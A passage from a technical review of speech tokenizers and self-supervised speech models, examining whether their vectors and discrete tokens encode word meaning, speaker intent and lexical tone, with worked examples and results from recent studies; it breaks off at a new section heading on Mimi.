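$$d(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{edits}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

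"Dog" and "dig" have three sounds each and differ only in the vowel, so their distance is 1/3, or 0.33. "Puppy" has four sounds and shares none with "dog", so their distance is 4/4, or 1. Pairs at 0.4 or less count as near-homophones, and about one random pair in a thousand is that close. The synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning. Random pairs served as the lower baseline, and two recordings of the same word served as the upper baseline.

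In the main tests, the researchers cut each word out of its sentence, ran it through the model alone and averaged the frame vectors. They then took the cosine of the angle between two words' averages. These models' vectors tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words can score close to 1. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average cosine for random pairs. In an example with invented numbers, random pairs average 0.90, "dog" and "dig" score 0.95, and "dog" and "puppy" score 0.91. The corrected scores are 0.05 for "dog" and "dig" and 0.01 for "dog" and "puppy".

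The team tested wav2vec2 and HuBERT in two sizes each, WavLM-Large, and the multilingual XLS-R. In every layer of every model, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs. Restricting the HuBERT comparison to one speaker at a time gave nearly the same results.

The ordering is solid, but the comparison is a little uneven. WordNet groups "study" with "learn", "read" and "take" in one sense and with "report" in another, and a word cut out of its sentence doesn't show which sense is meant. Many of the synonym pairs are therefore loose, while the near-homophones come from the closest thousandth of all pairs by sound. Closeness in meaning and closeness in sound have no common scale here, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much.

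The small advantage of synonyms over random pairs is not safe evidence of meaning either. WordNet synonyms always share a part of speech, while random pairs often don't, so grammar or word length could account for some of it. Choi and colleagues also found that English words were somewhat similar to their translations, even in WavLM, which was trained only on English. But that similarity could also come from sound, since some translations sound alike, such as "music" and Italian "musica".

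### The same test on codecs

None of those vectors had been quantised. In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four codecs: EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and the MiMo-Audio tokenizer. At each depth, they summed the decoded codebook vectors from all stages up to that point, then measured the straight-line distance between words.

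All four codecs kept much more phonetic structure than lexical structure. In EnCodec and DAC, which are trained only to reconstruct sound, synonyms were often no closer than random pairs from the early or middle codebooks onward. In Mimi and MiMo, the structure increased with depth, and Mimi levelled off sooner. MiMo's result is more informative because its training heavily weights text prediction. But "cold" and "chilly" are spelled differently in a transcript, so training on transcripts rewards keeping synonyms apart as much as any other two words.

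Using more codebooks in EnCodec and DAC adds tokens without removing any, so the tokens can't lose information. Shi and colleagues describe the effect as a fading of information, but it is the first token's share of the distance between recordings that shrinks. Later codebooks add fine detail that differs between almost any two recordings, and this detail can outweigh whatever made "dog" and "dig" similar. The settings also matter, because Shi and colleagues ran Mimi at 4,400 bits per second, four times the rate Moshi uses.

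They then checked the phonetic result against real-time MRI films of the speakers' vocal tracts, seen from the side. They measured the width of the airway along 120 lines between the lips and the larynx and compared these widths with the codec vectors. For this they used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of two sets of measurements that rise and fall together. The correlation fell with depth in EnCodec and DAC and rose in Mimi and MiMo. Mimi's first codebook, the one that imitates WavLM, correlated strongly with the airway widths. The remaining codebooks also built up a substantial correlation without the first.

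Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the codecs encode how people produce speech and that the phonetic result is not just a by-product of acoustic similarity. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the shape of the mouth largely determines the sound, so any faithful representation of the sound should correlate with that shape. They also report no result for a plain spectrogram. The experiment does confirm that Mimi's so-called semantic codebook gained phonetic information from WavLM.

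### Do speech and text vectors have the same neighbours?

In Moshi and MiMo-Audio, the language model receives vectors for text as well as for speech. Shi and colleagues compared the two sets word by word, before the language model's layers had processed them. The sets have different coordinates, so the distance from a spoken "cold" to a written "cold" is meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by measuring whether words that are similar in one set are also similar in the other.

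In its linear form, let $X$ hold one row per spoken word and $Y$ one row per written word, in the same order, with each column's mean subtracted. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then list how similar each word is to every other word within its own set, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the two tables agree up to scale. Rotating either set of vectors makes no difference.

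A CKA score needs a baseline because it can be well above zero even when the match is worse than chance. Suppose each word is represented by one number, and "cold", "gold" and "chilly" have speech values of 1, 1 and −2 and text values of 1, −2 and 1. The nearest neighbour of "cold" is then "gold" in speech but "chilly" in text, yet CKA is 9/36, or 0.25. If the text values are assigned to the three words at random, the score is 1 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so the chance average is 0.5.

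Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122. Shuffling the pairs of spoken and written words lowered the scores to about 0.242 and 0.068, so the correct pairing added only 0.087 and 0.054. Shi and colleagues suspect that Mimi's raw score is higher because its vectors have few effective dimensions, a property inherited from WavLM. This is the same problem as in the example above.

The gains are small, but it is hard to say how small without a ceiling, such as the score between two text models, since a perfect 1.0 is not a realistic target. The part of the score above chance may also reflect sound rather than meaning, because words with similar spellings may have similar text vectors and usually sound similar.

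### Trained probes on whole sentences

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*. They took 116,300 sentence pairs from two text benchmarks and used a speech synthesiser to read them all in one voice. The sentences in each pair differ in a single word or word ending, and only one is acceptable. Of the 71 tasks, 67 test grammar ("The hospital appreciates Claire" against "The hospitals appreciates Claire"). The other four test knowledge of concepts ("A kettle is used for boiling" against "A hammer is used for boiling").

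For each layer, they averaged the vectors over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Chance accuracy is 50%. The results below are for each model's best layer.

| Model class | Examples | Grammar | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised models | HuBERT, wav2vec2, WavLM | Over 90% on syntax, 80–90% on word endings | About 60% |
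| Speech recognition encoders | Whisper, S2T | No better than the self-supervised models | No better than the self-supervised models |
| Encoders of audio-language models | Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio | Better than the recognition encoders | Weaker than on grammar, at most about 65% |
| Codec | EnCodec | Chance | Chance |

He et al. probed only the encoders of the audio-language models, so the scores don't measure what the language models themselves encode. They conclude that speech models encode form better than meaning, and that models can learn rich grammar from audio alone.

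The grammar scores probably overstate how much grammar the probes recover. He et al. argue that a probe has to rely on the grammatical rule because the two sentences share almost all their words. That holds for a text model that compares the probabilities of two sentences, but a trained probe can learn to spot individual words instead. For example, one pair contrasts "Even Suzanne has really joked around" with the unacceptable "Even Suzanne has ever joked around". If "ever" appears in all the unacceptable sentences of that task, the probe only has to detect that word. Networks with random weights also scored above chance on syntax but near chance on concepts, which fits this explanation. The word "hammer" isn't a similar clue, because it can also appear in an acceptable sentence, such as one about nails.

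The synthesised speech may also have contained acoustic cues to the syntax. In the self-supervised models, the evidence for syntax was strongest 500 to 600 milliseconds before the critical word began. This could be because these models process the sentence in both directions and so have access to later words. But if the synthesiser plans its timing and pitch from the whole text, the two recordings may already differ at that point.

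A score of 60% on concepts is low. A probe that is right 60% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6, provides only 0.03 of a possible one bit of information. But the task tests whether the model relates words across a sentence, which is harder than placing "cold" near "chilly". Because the frames are averaged, a linear probe can't detect whether "kettle" and "boiling" belong together unless the model has already combined them. The models could therefore score low even if they represent the meaning of "kettle".

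The study's only result on quantised tokens is for EnCodec, where the probe performed at chance. He and colleagues take this to confirm that the codec has no linguistically relevant structure. But the tokens must carry information about the words, because EnCodec's decoder can rebuild the sentence from them, and a listener to the rebuilt audio can hear whether the speaker said "really" or "ever". The result shows only that this probe failed to recover that information. He and colleagues write that they accessed the "discrete codes" at each quantiser, which could mean that the probe received either token numbers or codebook vectors. If it received token numbers, averaging them over a sentence would have destroyed nearly all the information.

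### Clusters of words

Self-supervised units come from clustering, so it helps to know what the speech vectors in a cluster have in common. In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues (2025) grouped word vectors from each layer of several models into 600 clusters and compared these with lists of grammatical and semantic categories. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to it. The score averages the share of clusters that match some category and the share of categories that appear in some cluster.

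In BERT, the text model, clusters matched such categories from the first layers. In HuBERT, these clusters appeared only in the middle layers and peaked in the upper ones, but were always less prominent than in BERT. The speech side of SpeechT5, which was trained jointly on text, followed the same trend. For example, BERT had a cluster of nationalities and ethnicities, while HuBERT had one of names beginning with the "j" sound and another of names ending in "-ton". The members of both HuBERT clusters share more than sound, since they are all names, but sound determines which names are grouped together.

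Ersoy and colleagues speculate that speech models have less capacity left for meaning because they must also handle voices and intonation, but the clusters can't test this. In a comparison of versions of HuBERT and BERT trained for sentiment, HuBERT came close to BERT on positive sentences (93.3% against 95.0%) and fell further behind on negative ones (87.5% against 93.2%). So training can extract a good deal of information from HuBERT that its clusters don't show, although recognising words like "awful" would help a lot on this task.

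The layer a tokenizer draws on also matters. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch. They compared the models' word vectors with fastText's, within one part of speech at a time and excluding pairs of recordings of the same word. They also tested whether the models separate Dutch homophones. In HuBERT's second round of training, both measures peaked before the last layers and then dropped, while word form stayed easy to separate. A tokenizer that clusters the final layer would therefore start from vectors that have lost some of whatever these tests detect.

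de Heer Kloots and colleagues are careful about calling it meaning. They point to fastText's mixture of form and meaning, and to the chance that speakers pronounce supposed homophones slightly differently. Many of their homophones are also forms of one word, such as the singular "brigade" and the plural "brigaden", so telling them apart takes grammar more than knowledge of what a brigade is.

### Why both results can hold

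A word can lie far from its synonyms in a space where a probe still reads its meaning perfectly. Suppose each word has three numbers, two for sound and one that is 1 for animals and −1 for everything else:

| Word | Sound | Sound | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| dig | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| puppy | 0 | 10 | 1 |

"Dog" is 2.2 from "dig" and 14.1 from "puppy", so this space fails the word-pair test badly. Yet a linear probe that uses only the last column is always correct. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) raise this objection to the cosine test, arguing that irrelevant dimensions can mask information that a few dimensions represent well. Choi and colleagues had already warned that the distance between vectors is not the same as the presence of information.

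If k-means rounds the vectors for these three words to only two tokens, it puts "dog" and "dig" together at their midpoint, (9.5, 0, 0), and gives "puppy" its own token. The animal column averages out to zero, so no probe can tell from the token whether the word was "dog" or "dig". Because clustering keeps large differences and loses small ones, the distance tests are a better guide to what will survive in the tokens than a successful probe on the vectors before rounding. (Choi and colleagues make a similar point about clusters.) Real tokens cover frames, so "dog" and "dig" would still differ in the tokens for the vowel, and a reader of the whole sequence could identify the word, but any trace of meaning beyond the word's identity may disappear.

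HuBERT's vectors hold more than the local sound before they are rounded to discrete tokens. Huo and Dunbar trained a linear probe to identify the current word, out of 8,217, from a single frame, and it was right somewhat more than 90% of the time in HuBERT's ninth and tenth layers. Subtracting an estimate of what each speech sound contributes to a vector barely changed the pattern. Subtracting the contribution of three-sound sequences lowered accuracy much more, but in those layers it stayed well above the 50.3% expected from guessing based on the three sounds. Each frame's vector therefore seems to encode which word the frame belongs to.

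Huo and Dunbar don't claim that this mark includes meaning. They also explain why a successful probe for a meaning-related property is weak evidence of meaning. A word's sounds are usually enough to identify it, and the word determines the property, so a probe can learn to label the sound pattern of "puppy" as "animal" using only information about sound.

The best evidence that self-supervised vectors hold some meaning comes from whole sentences. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, trained linear maps from a sentence's averaged speech vectors to a text encoder's vector for its English version. They measured how often a map's output was closest to the correct sentence among 350 test sentences, where chance is about 0.3%. Maps trained separately for each of 39 non-English languages averaged 36% with the speech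 model w2v-BERT 2.0.

Some of that is learned association between sounds and words, since WavLM, which was trained only on English, reached 13%. But a map can't have learned these associations for a language missing from its training data. On such languages, the largest model, OmniASR-7B, reached 33%. It still reached 31% on sentences containing names after the researchers replaced the names in the English text with generic words. Loanwords other than names may have helped, and single-speaker Bible recordings inflated scores, with WavLM reaching 48%. Even so, the results for unseen languages are difficult to explain by sound alone.

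Krahn and Fosler-Lussier used only continuous vectors, as did Choi, Huo and Dunbar, and Ersoy and their colleagues. Shi and colleagues used codebook vectors, but measured distances instead of training a probe, and did not include HuBERT units or CosyVoice's tokens. A decisive experiment would train a probe for word meaning on quantised tokens and test it on new words, including "poppy" to detect a probe that has learned only the sound of "puppy".

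### The name "semantic token"

Researchers disagree about whether to call speech tokens "semantic". Arora and colleagues cite Borsos and colleagues (2023) for the term "semantic tokens" but reject it, arguing that these units resemble speech sounds and typically carry no semantic content. They use "phonetic tokens" instead, as does *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026). Guo and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep the old name for consistency with earlier work. *Entropy-based Coarse and Compressed Semantic Speech Representation Learning* (2025) also keeps it, though it acknowledges that tokens from self-supervised models may mainly encode phonetic structure.

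The term "phonetic" also has problems. Arora and colleagues also apply it to tokens from speech recognisers, whose training pushes them towards words. HuBERT units may not fit the term either, since *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) cites a finding that they correspond to events smaller than a speech sound. That paper instead uses "Discrete Speech Representation Tokens", a clumsy name that describes how researchers make the tokens but not what they contain.

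Calling HuBERT units "semantic" can mislead readers about what an experiment measured. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) measures the "linguistic content" of codec tokens by how consistently each token goes with particular HuBERT units from a set of 100. It finds most of this content in the first codebook, but also a considerable amount in Mimi's later codebooks, which Mimi's designers had meant to prevent. The paper suggests that Mimi's low frame rate may be responsible, since each 80-millisecond frame spans four HuBERT units. Because the measure relies on HuBERT units, the finding mostly concerns sound. A reader who takes the units to be semantic would conclude that Mimi's later codebooks encode meaning.

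## Can a probe read what a speaker intends?

An intent classifier takes a recorded command and picks the action the speaker wants from a fixed list. Choi and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 99% for a frozen speech model with a small classifier on top, measured on Fluent Speech Commands, the best-known test of this kind. The high accuracy is mostly due to the test itself. Choi and colleagues also found that such models place "dog" closer to "dig" than to "puppy", and if the models' vectors hold so little word meaning, intent should be difficult to read from them.

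### Where the commands come from

*Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced Fluent Speech Commands, a set of 30,043 recordings by 97 speakers. Each recording is labelled with an action, an object and a location, so "turn on the lights" is labelled "activate, lights, none". The labels form 31 combinations, and each combination is an intent. The speakers read from a list of only 248 phrases. *SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020) counts 96 distinct words in those phrases.

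Snips SmartLights is smaller, with 1,660 utterances from 21 speakers and six intents, such as switching on a light (*Speak or Chat with Me*, 2021). Each recording is of a different sentence (*Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models*, 2019), so a model can't succeed by recognising a sentence from training. SLURP is the largest of the three, with 72,277 recordings, 177 speakers and 6,467 distinct words. Its labels combine 18 scenarios, such as "calendar", with 46 actions, such as "create entry".

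In both Fluent Speech Commands and SLURP, each phrase had an intent label before anyone recorded it. Lugosch and colleagues collected phrases for each intent and then recorded them. For SLURP, annotators labelled written commands, which participants later read aloud. A sarcastic reading of "turn off the lights" would have received the same label as a sincere one, so a score on either dataset can't show that a model gets intent from tone of voice.

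### Counting words

Choi and colleagues asked whether word identity alone is enough for these tests. They turned each transcript into a bag of words, a list of how often each vocabulary word occurs, which discards word order and gives no information about what any word means. A small invented example shows how far this goes:

| Command | "on" | "off" | "lights" | "heat" | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
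| Switch the lights on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Lights on |
| Lights on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Lights on |
| Turn off the lights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lights off |
| Turn up the heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Heat up |

A decision tree classifies a command by checking one count at a time, and here it needs two checks. If "heat" occurs, the intent is to turn the heat up. Otherwise, the intent is lights off if "off" occurs and lights on if it doesn't. Replacing "heat" with "zib" and "off" with "wug" throughout would not change the tree's accuracy.

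On the real data, such a tree reached 100% on the original Fluent Speech Commands test set and on a harder version with different speakers. On the remaining Fluent Speech Commands and Snips tests, it almost always matched or beat a single layer trained on vectors from self-supervised speech models. WavLM-Large did best among the speech models.

The tree received correct transcripts while the speech models had to work from audio, so the models' lower scores don't show that they lack semantic information. But the experiment does show that a perfect score requires no knowledge of meaning, so a score of 99% isn't evidence of it. Choi and colleagues suggest that a speech model that beat the tree would have to contain semantic information. That seems slightly too generous, because the tree treats "light" and "lights" as unrelated words, whereas a speech model gives them similar vectors because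 they sound alike. This similarity could be enough for the model to beat the tree on new sentences.

Lugosch and colleagues had already seen a model misinterpret a command by relying on sound. If its training commands mention only "bedroom" and "washroom", and someone then says "bathroom", the model chooses the bedroom.

*ProsodyLM* (2025) describes a speech language model that receives a transcript together with a description of its prosody. It uses intent classification on Fluent Speech Commands to check that adding prosody hasn't damaged the model's handling of text, and compares the model with text-only versions of Llama. This use of the dataset fits the results above.

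### What happens with new phrases

Every phrase in the original test set of Fluent Speech Commands also occurs in the training set. *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* (Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2021) re-splits the recordings to fix this. The "unseen" split holds out whole phrases while keeping the mix of intents about the same. In the "challenge" split, the held-out phrases also share as few words and word pairs as possible with the training set. Each split has a second test set with familiar phrases and new speakers.

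They tested the network from Lugosch and colleagues, which had been trained to recognise sounds and words in audiobooks. In the version below, the layers trained on audiobooks stayed frozen and only the intent layers were trained on the commands. The last column shows the effect of also giving the intent layers fastText word vectors, weighted by the network's predictions of which word was spoken.

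| Test set | New to the model | Accuracy, % | With word vectors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Speakers | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Unseen, speakers | Speakers | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| Challenge, speakers | Speakers | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Unseen, phrases | Phrases | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| Challenge, phrases | Phrases | 73.4 | 75.5 |

The model loses a quarter of its accuracy when the phrases are new and unlike the old ones. Word vectors add about two points on new phrases and hardly anything elsewhere, which suggests that knowing two words are related helps only on new phrases. Text classifiers showed the same pattern more strongly. BERT's word representations raised the accuracy of a transcript-based classifier by 12% on the challenge phrases.

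The losses on new speakers must instead come from errors in recognising the words, because word counts are enough for a perfect score when the phrases are familiar. The original test set had only native English speakers, and the new speaker sets are more varied.

Even the challenge phrases consist mostly of familiar words. Their overlap with the training set is 91 out of 100 for single words and 70 for word pairs, so a model can do well by recombining words it knows. Lugosch and colleagues trained a model on "turn on the lights", "turn off the lights" and "switch on the lights", and it then handled "switch off the lights" correctly. This takes more than memorising sentences, but it doesn't require knowing that "washroom" means "bathroom".

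### Discrete tokens against continuous features

None of these experiments used discrete tokens. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of input on SLURP. They took vectors from the last layer of HuBERT-Large or WavLM-Large. For the discrete version, they clustered the vectors into 2,000 units, merged repeats, and combined frequent sequences into a vocabulary of 6,000 tokens. For the continuous version, they joined each pair of neighbouring vectors and passed the result through one linear layer. They then fine-tuned a language model to name the intent.

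| Speech model | Language model | Tokens, % | Continuous, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 57.0 | 76.8 | 19.8 |
| WavLM | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 81.4 | 21.4 |
| HuBERT | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.4 | 86.8 | 23.4 |
| WavLM | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.0 | 85.6 | 18.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that the gap between tokens and continuous features tends to grow as the language model gets larger. For intent, the gap grew with HuBERT but shrank with WavLM.

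In the same study, part of the loss of about 20 points came from difficulty recognising words, which gives reason to doubt that rounding destroys intent. On clean audiobooks, tokens gave fewer errors than continuous features at identifying speech sounds, in all four combinations. SLURP is harder to hear, with varied accents and some distant microphones, and Wang and colleagues suspected that poor recognition of basic sounds was lowering the accuracy of tokens there. They trained the small Qwen model to transcribe SLURP before training it on intent. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 66.4% with HuBERT tokens and from 76.8% to 81.2% with continuous features, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

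Some of that remainder may also come from learning. Like a probe on bare token numbers, the language model has to learn every token separately, and the rarest fifth of the tokens make up only about 5% of occurrences in the speech corpus where the team counted them. Because the whole system is trainable, the scores measure what a language model can learn from each input in a given amount of training, not what a linear probe could read.

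The study has no transcript-only baseline, but Bastianelli and colleagues provide a rough one. Given correct transcripts, a text model from 2019 identified scenario and action together 84.8% of the time. If the labels are the same, the best speech system in the table performs about as well as that model.

### Is anything beyond the transcript read?

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives this question a precise form. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the label. The acoustic surplus is the information about the label that the audio has and the transcript lacks:

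$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y).$$

If the surplus is close to zero, Billa's hypothesis predicts that an audio model will behave like a cascade, in which a speech recogniser passes text to the same language model. The two systems should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

Earlier comparisons often paired the recogniser with a different language model from the one inside the audio model, so a difference in reasoning could pass for a difference in hearing. Billa gave the recogniser Whisper the matching language model for each of three open audio models. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

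$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two systems that agree on 90% of the items in a task where chance agreement is 50% have a kappa of 0.8.

Ultravox, an audio model built on Llama 3.1, had a kappa of 0.93 with its matched cascade on sorting news by topic, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. With a mismatched language model in the cascade, kappa on commonsense questions was only 0.65. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Some of these shared errors are debatable. For example, both systems filed a story about Cisco and Microsoft partnering on business software under business, as many readers would, but the official label was science and technology. Questionable labels can't explain, however, why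 the overlap was consistently higher with matched language models.

The hypothesis holds better for some models than others. Qwen2-Audio's kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. These tasks also used synthetic readings of written text, so the audio carried no meaning beyond the words.

Emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue are a better test. Ultravox's agreement with its cascade fell to 0.52 and 0.55, but disagreeing with the cascade didn't make it more accurate. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 identified emotions correctly 51.8% of the time without access to the voice, compared with 39.8% for Ultravox, 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 51.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini had a clear lead on sarcasm, with 68.1% against 60.0%, but Billa did not test a matched cascade for Gemini, so that lead could come from better use of the audio or better reasoning.

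Billa also looked for the transcript inside Ultravox. He applied the model's output layer to its last hidden states at the audio positions and gave the most probable words to a separate copy of Llama. Only about a third of these words appeared in the true transcript. Llama's answers still agreed closely with Ultravox's on news topics (kappa 0.94), but much less on sentiment (0.14), presumably because losing a "not" changes the sentiment of a sentence more than its topic. This method therefore recovers enough of the model's internal text to label a topic, but not enough to account for finer judgements such as sentiment.

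Linear regression on the last layer Billa examined still explained 31% of the variance in pitch for Ultravox and 48% for Qwen2-Audio. He concludes that the models retain tone but largely fail to use it.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to separate the emotion in a speaker's words from the emotion in their voice. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion cover four kinds of recording: neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in an emotional voice; words and voice that match; words and voice that conflict, as in sarcasm; and only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

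A model that nearly always answers "neutral" can score well if many of the correct answers are neutral. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy each model would get by giving its usual mix of answers at random. If $p_i$ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion $i$ and $q_i$ is that emotion's share of the correct answers, this accuracy is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. It appears in brackets below, for models that received only audio.

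| Recording | Always the commonest answer, % | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % | Qwen3-Omni, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9 | 34.9 (12.8) | 29.3 (11.3) |
| Words and voice match | 26.5 | 37.6 (16.9) | 42.4 (15.8) |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0 | 36.9 (22.5) | 37.4 (26.7) |
| No words | 32.6 | 15.7 (9.3) | 21.0 (12.6) |

These two models did more than "just transcribe". When the words were neutral and only the voice could help, they scored more than twice what their answering habits alone would give. But they picked up little from the voice, and on laughs and sighs they scored lower than someone who always gave the most common answer. Adding a transcript to the neutral sentences lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 41.7%. All these models date from 2025, and Alibaba has since replaced its two.

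### What a convincing intent probe would need

Emotion is different from intent, since a speaker can sound annoyed whether they are asking for the window to be shut or asking for nothing. A test of whether a probe detects intent would need recordings of the same words spoken with different intents. For example, "It's cold in here" could be a hint to shut the window in half the recordings and an idle remark in the other half. A classifier given only the transcript then couldn't do better than chance.

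The recordings would also need to include sentences that express the same intent in different words and are held out from training. A probe that has learned to recognise the hint in "It's cold in here" should also recognise it in "Were you born in a barn?" Otherwise, it may have learned only how people say the first sentence. The delivery also has to vary, because if speakers sigh with every hint, a probe that detects only sighs will pass the test.

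The last requirement is a strong baseline that sees only the transcript. In the bits introduced earlier, the quantity of interest is how much the vectors $h$ add once the words are known:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T, h).$$

If the transcript leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the intent, and the transcript and vectors together leave 0.45, the vectors add 0.15 bits. The transcript has to be accurate, or this gain will include information from words that the recogniser missed. This is a real risk, since *Speak or Chat with Me* reports an average word error rate of 25.6% for its transcripts of Fluent Speech Commands, while Arora and colleagues got 6.5% from Google's recogniser on the original test set. Even with an accurate transcript, some intents can't be recovered from an isolated recording because they depend on who is speaking to whom.

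No 2026 study appears to meet all these requirements. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) comes close to meeting the first. It pairs recordings with the same speaker and words, and swaps internal states between them in five audio models, but the recordings come from collections of emotional speech. *Hear2Act* (2026) addresses intent more directly. It has 480 scenarios in which a user's reply conveys something to an assistant either in explicit words or through prosody, and it compares assistants that differ only in how much of the reply they can access. It measures what the assistant does, so it can show that tone of voice did not change the decision, but not whether the model's hidden states encoded it.

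## What do speech tokens keep of tone and voice?

A model that takes in only tokens can't react to a tone of voice that its tokenizer has discarded. That matters because prosody can change what a sentence means. It can turn "It's cold in here" into a question, and stress on "here" suggests that another room is warmer. A pause turns "no more coffee" into "no, more coffee". In tone languages, pitch also distinguishes words. *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024) gives the Mandarin example "ma", which can mean "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold" depending on its tone.

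### How rounding erases pitch

Suppose a tokenizer works on vectors of two numbers, one that depends on the vowel and one that depends on the pitch:

| Syllable | Vowel | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| "ma", high | 10 | 1 |
| "ma", low | 10 | −1 |
| "mi", high | 0 | 1 |
| "mi", low | 0 | −1 |

K-means, the usual clustering method for self-supervised units, chooses centres that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. With two centres, the best positions are (10, 0) and (0, 0), for a total of 4. Splitting the syllables by pitch would put the centres at (5, 1) and (5, −1), for a total of 100. So both versions of "ma" get the same token, as "dog" and "dig" did in the earlier example. No probe on the token can recover the pitch, although a linear probe on the original vectors recovers it perfectly.

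A third centre would separate the two versions of one syllable and leave the other merged, and a fourth would separate everything. Real speech has many more sounds and contexts, so most of the extra centres separate other differences first. Adding a second codebook, as in a codec's residual quantisation, takes fewer entries. Subtracting each syllable's centre, (10, 0) or (0, 0), leaves either (0, 1) or (0, −1), so two more entries are enough to record the pitch of both syllables. With 40 sounds and four pitches, a single codebook would need 160 entries, while two codebooks could need only 44 if pitch shifts the vector in the same way for every sound.

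### Lexical tone in Mandarin and Yorùbá

Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, measured this loss on recordings of 400 Mandarin speakers and one Yorùbá speaker. They took vectors from HuBERT models trained on Mandarin and on African languages, rounded them in several ways, and trained probes to identify each vowel and its tone. The main probe was a small recurrent network that processes a vowel's codebook vectors in order, so it can track rising or falling pitch. When they averaged a vowel's vectors into one, they used logistic regression. The scores below are F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine how often the probe's answers are right with how many cases of each class it finds.

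| Vectors | Possible values per frame | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | No limit | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means, 500 clusters | 500 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Neural quantiser, 500 entries | 500 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Neural residual quantiser, 4 × 125 | 244 million | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Residual k-means, 50 + 450 | 22,500 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

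Ordinary k-means hardly affected vowel scores but lowered the tone score by 0.24 in Mandarin and 0.15 in Yorùbá. Averaging each vowel before clustering reduced the Mandarin tone score further, to 0.57, but left Yorùbá at 0.76. This fits the fact that Mandarin tones are mostly movements in pitch, while Yorùbá tones are mostly level. Increasing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the Mandarin tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87, and even 10,000 clusters did not reach the score for unrounded vectors.

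Residual k-means applies the idea behind the "ma" and "mi" example. Osakuade and King first sorted averaged speech sounds into 50 clusters, subtracted each sound's centre from its frames, and sorted what was left into 450 clusters. The second set of clusters captured tone much better than the first. But the method requires the start and end of each sound, which they took from a transcript.

Each method in the comparison had 500 stored entries. Matching the methods this way is reasonable for a language model, whose vocabulary grows with the number of entries. But the residual methods can still give each frame far more distinct values, so part of their advantage may come from extra capacity.

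The tone scores may also reflect word identity, not just pitch. Huo and Dunbar found that HuBERT's frames encode which word they belong to, and in a tone language the word determines the tone. Mandarin speakers change some tones in context. For example, a third tone before another third tone sounds like a second tone. The labels still give the dictionary tone, so a probe that recognises the word scores better in these cases than one that relies on pitch. The 0.94 for unrounded vectors may therefore overstate how well they encode pitch, and some of the drop after rounding may be a loss of word identity. Testing on words missing from the training data would help separate pitch from word identity.

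### Questions and statements in Mimi

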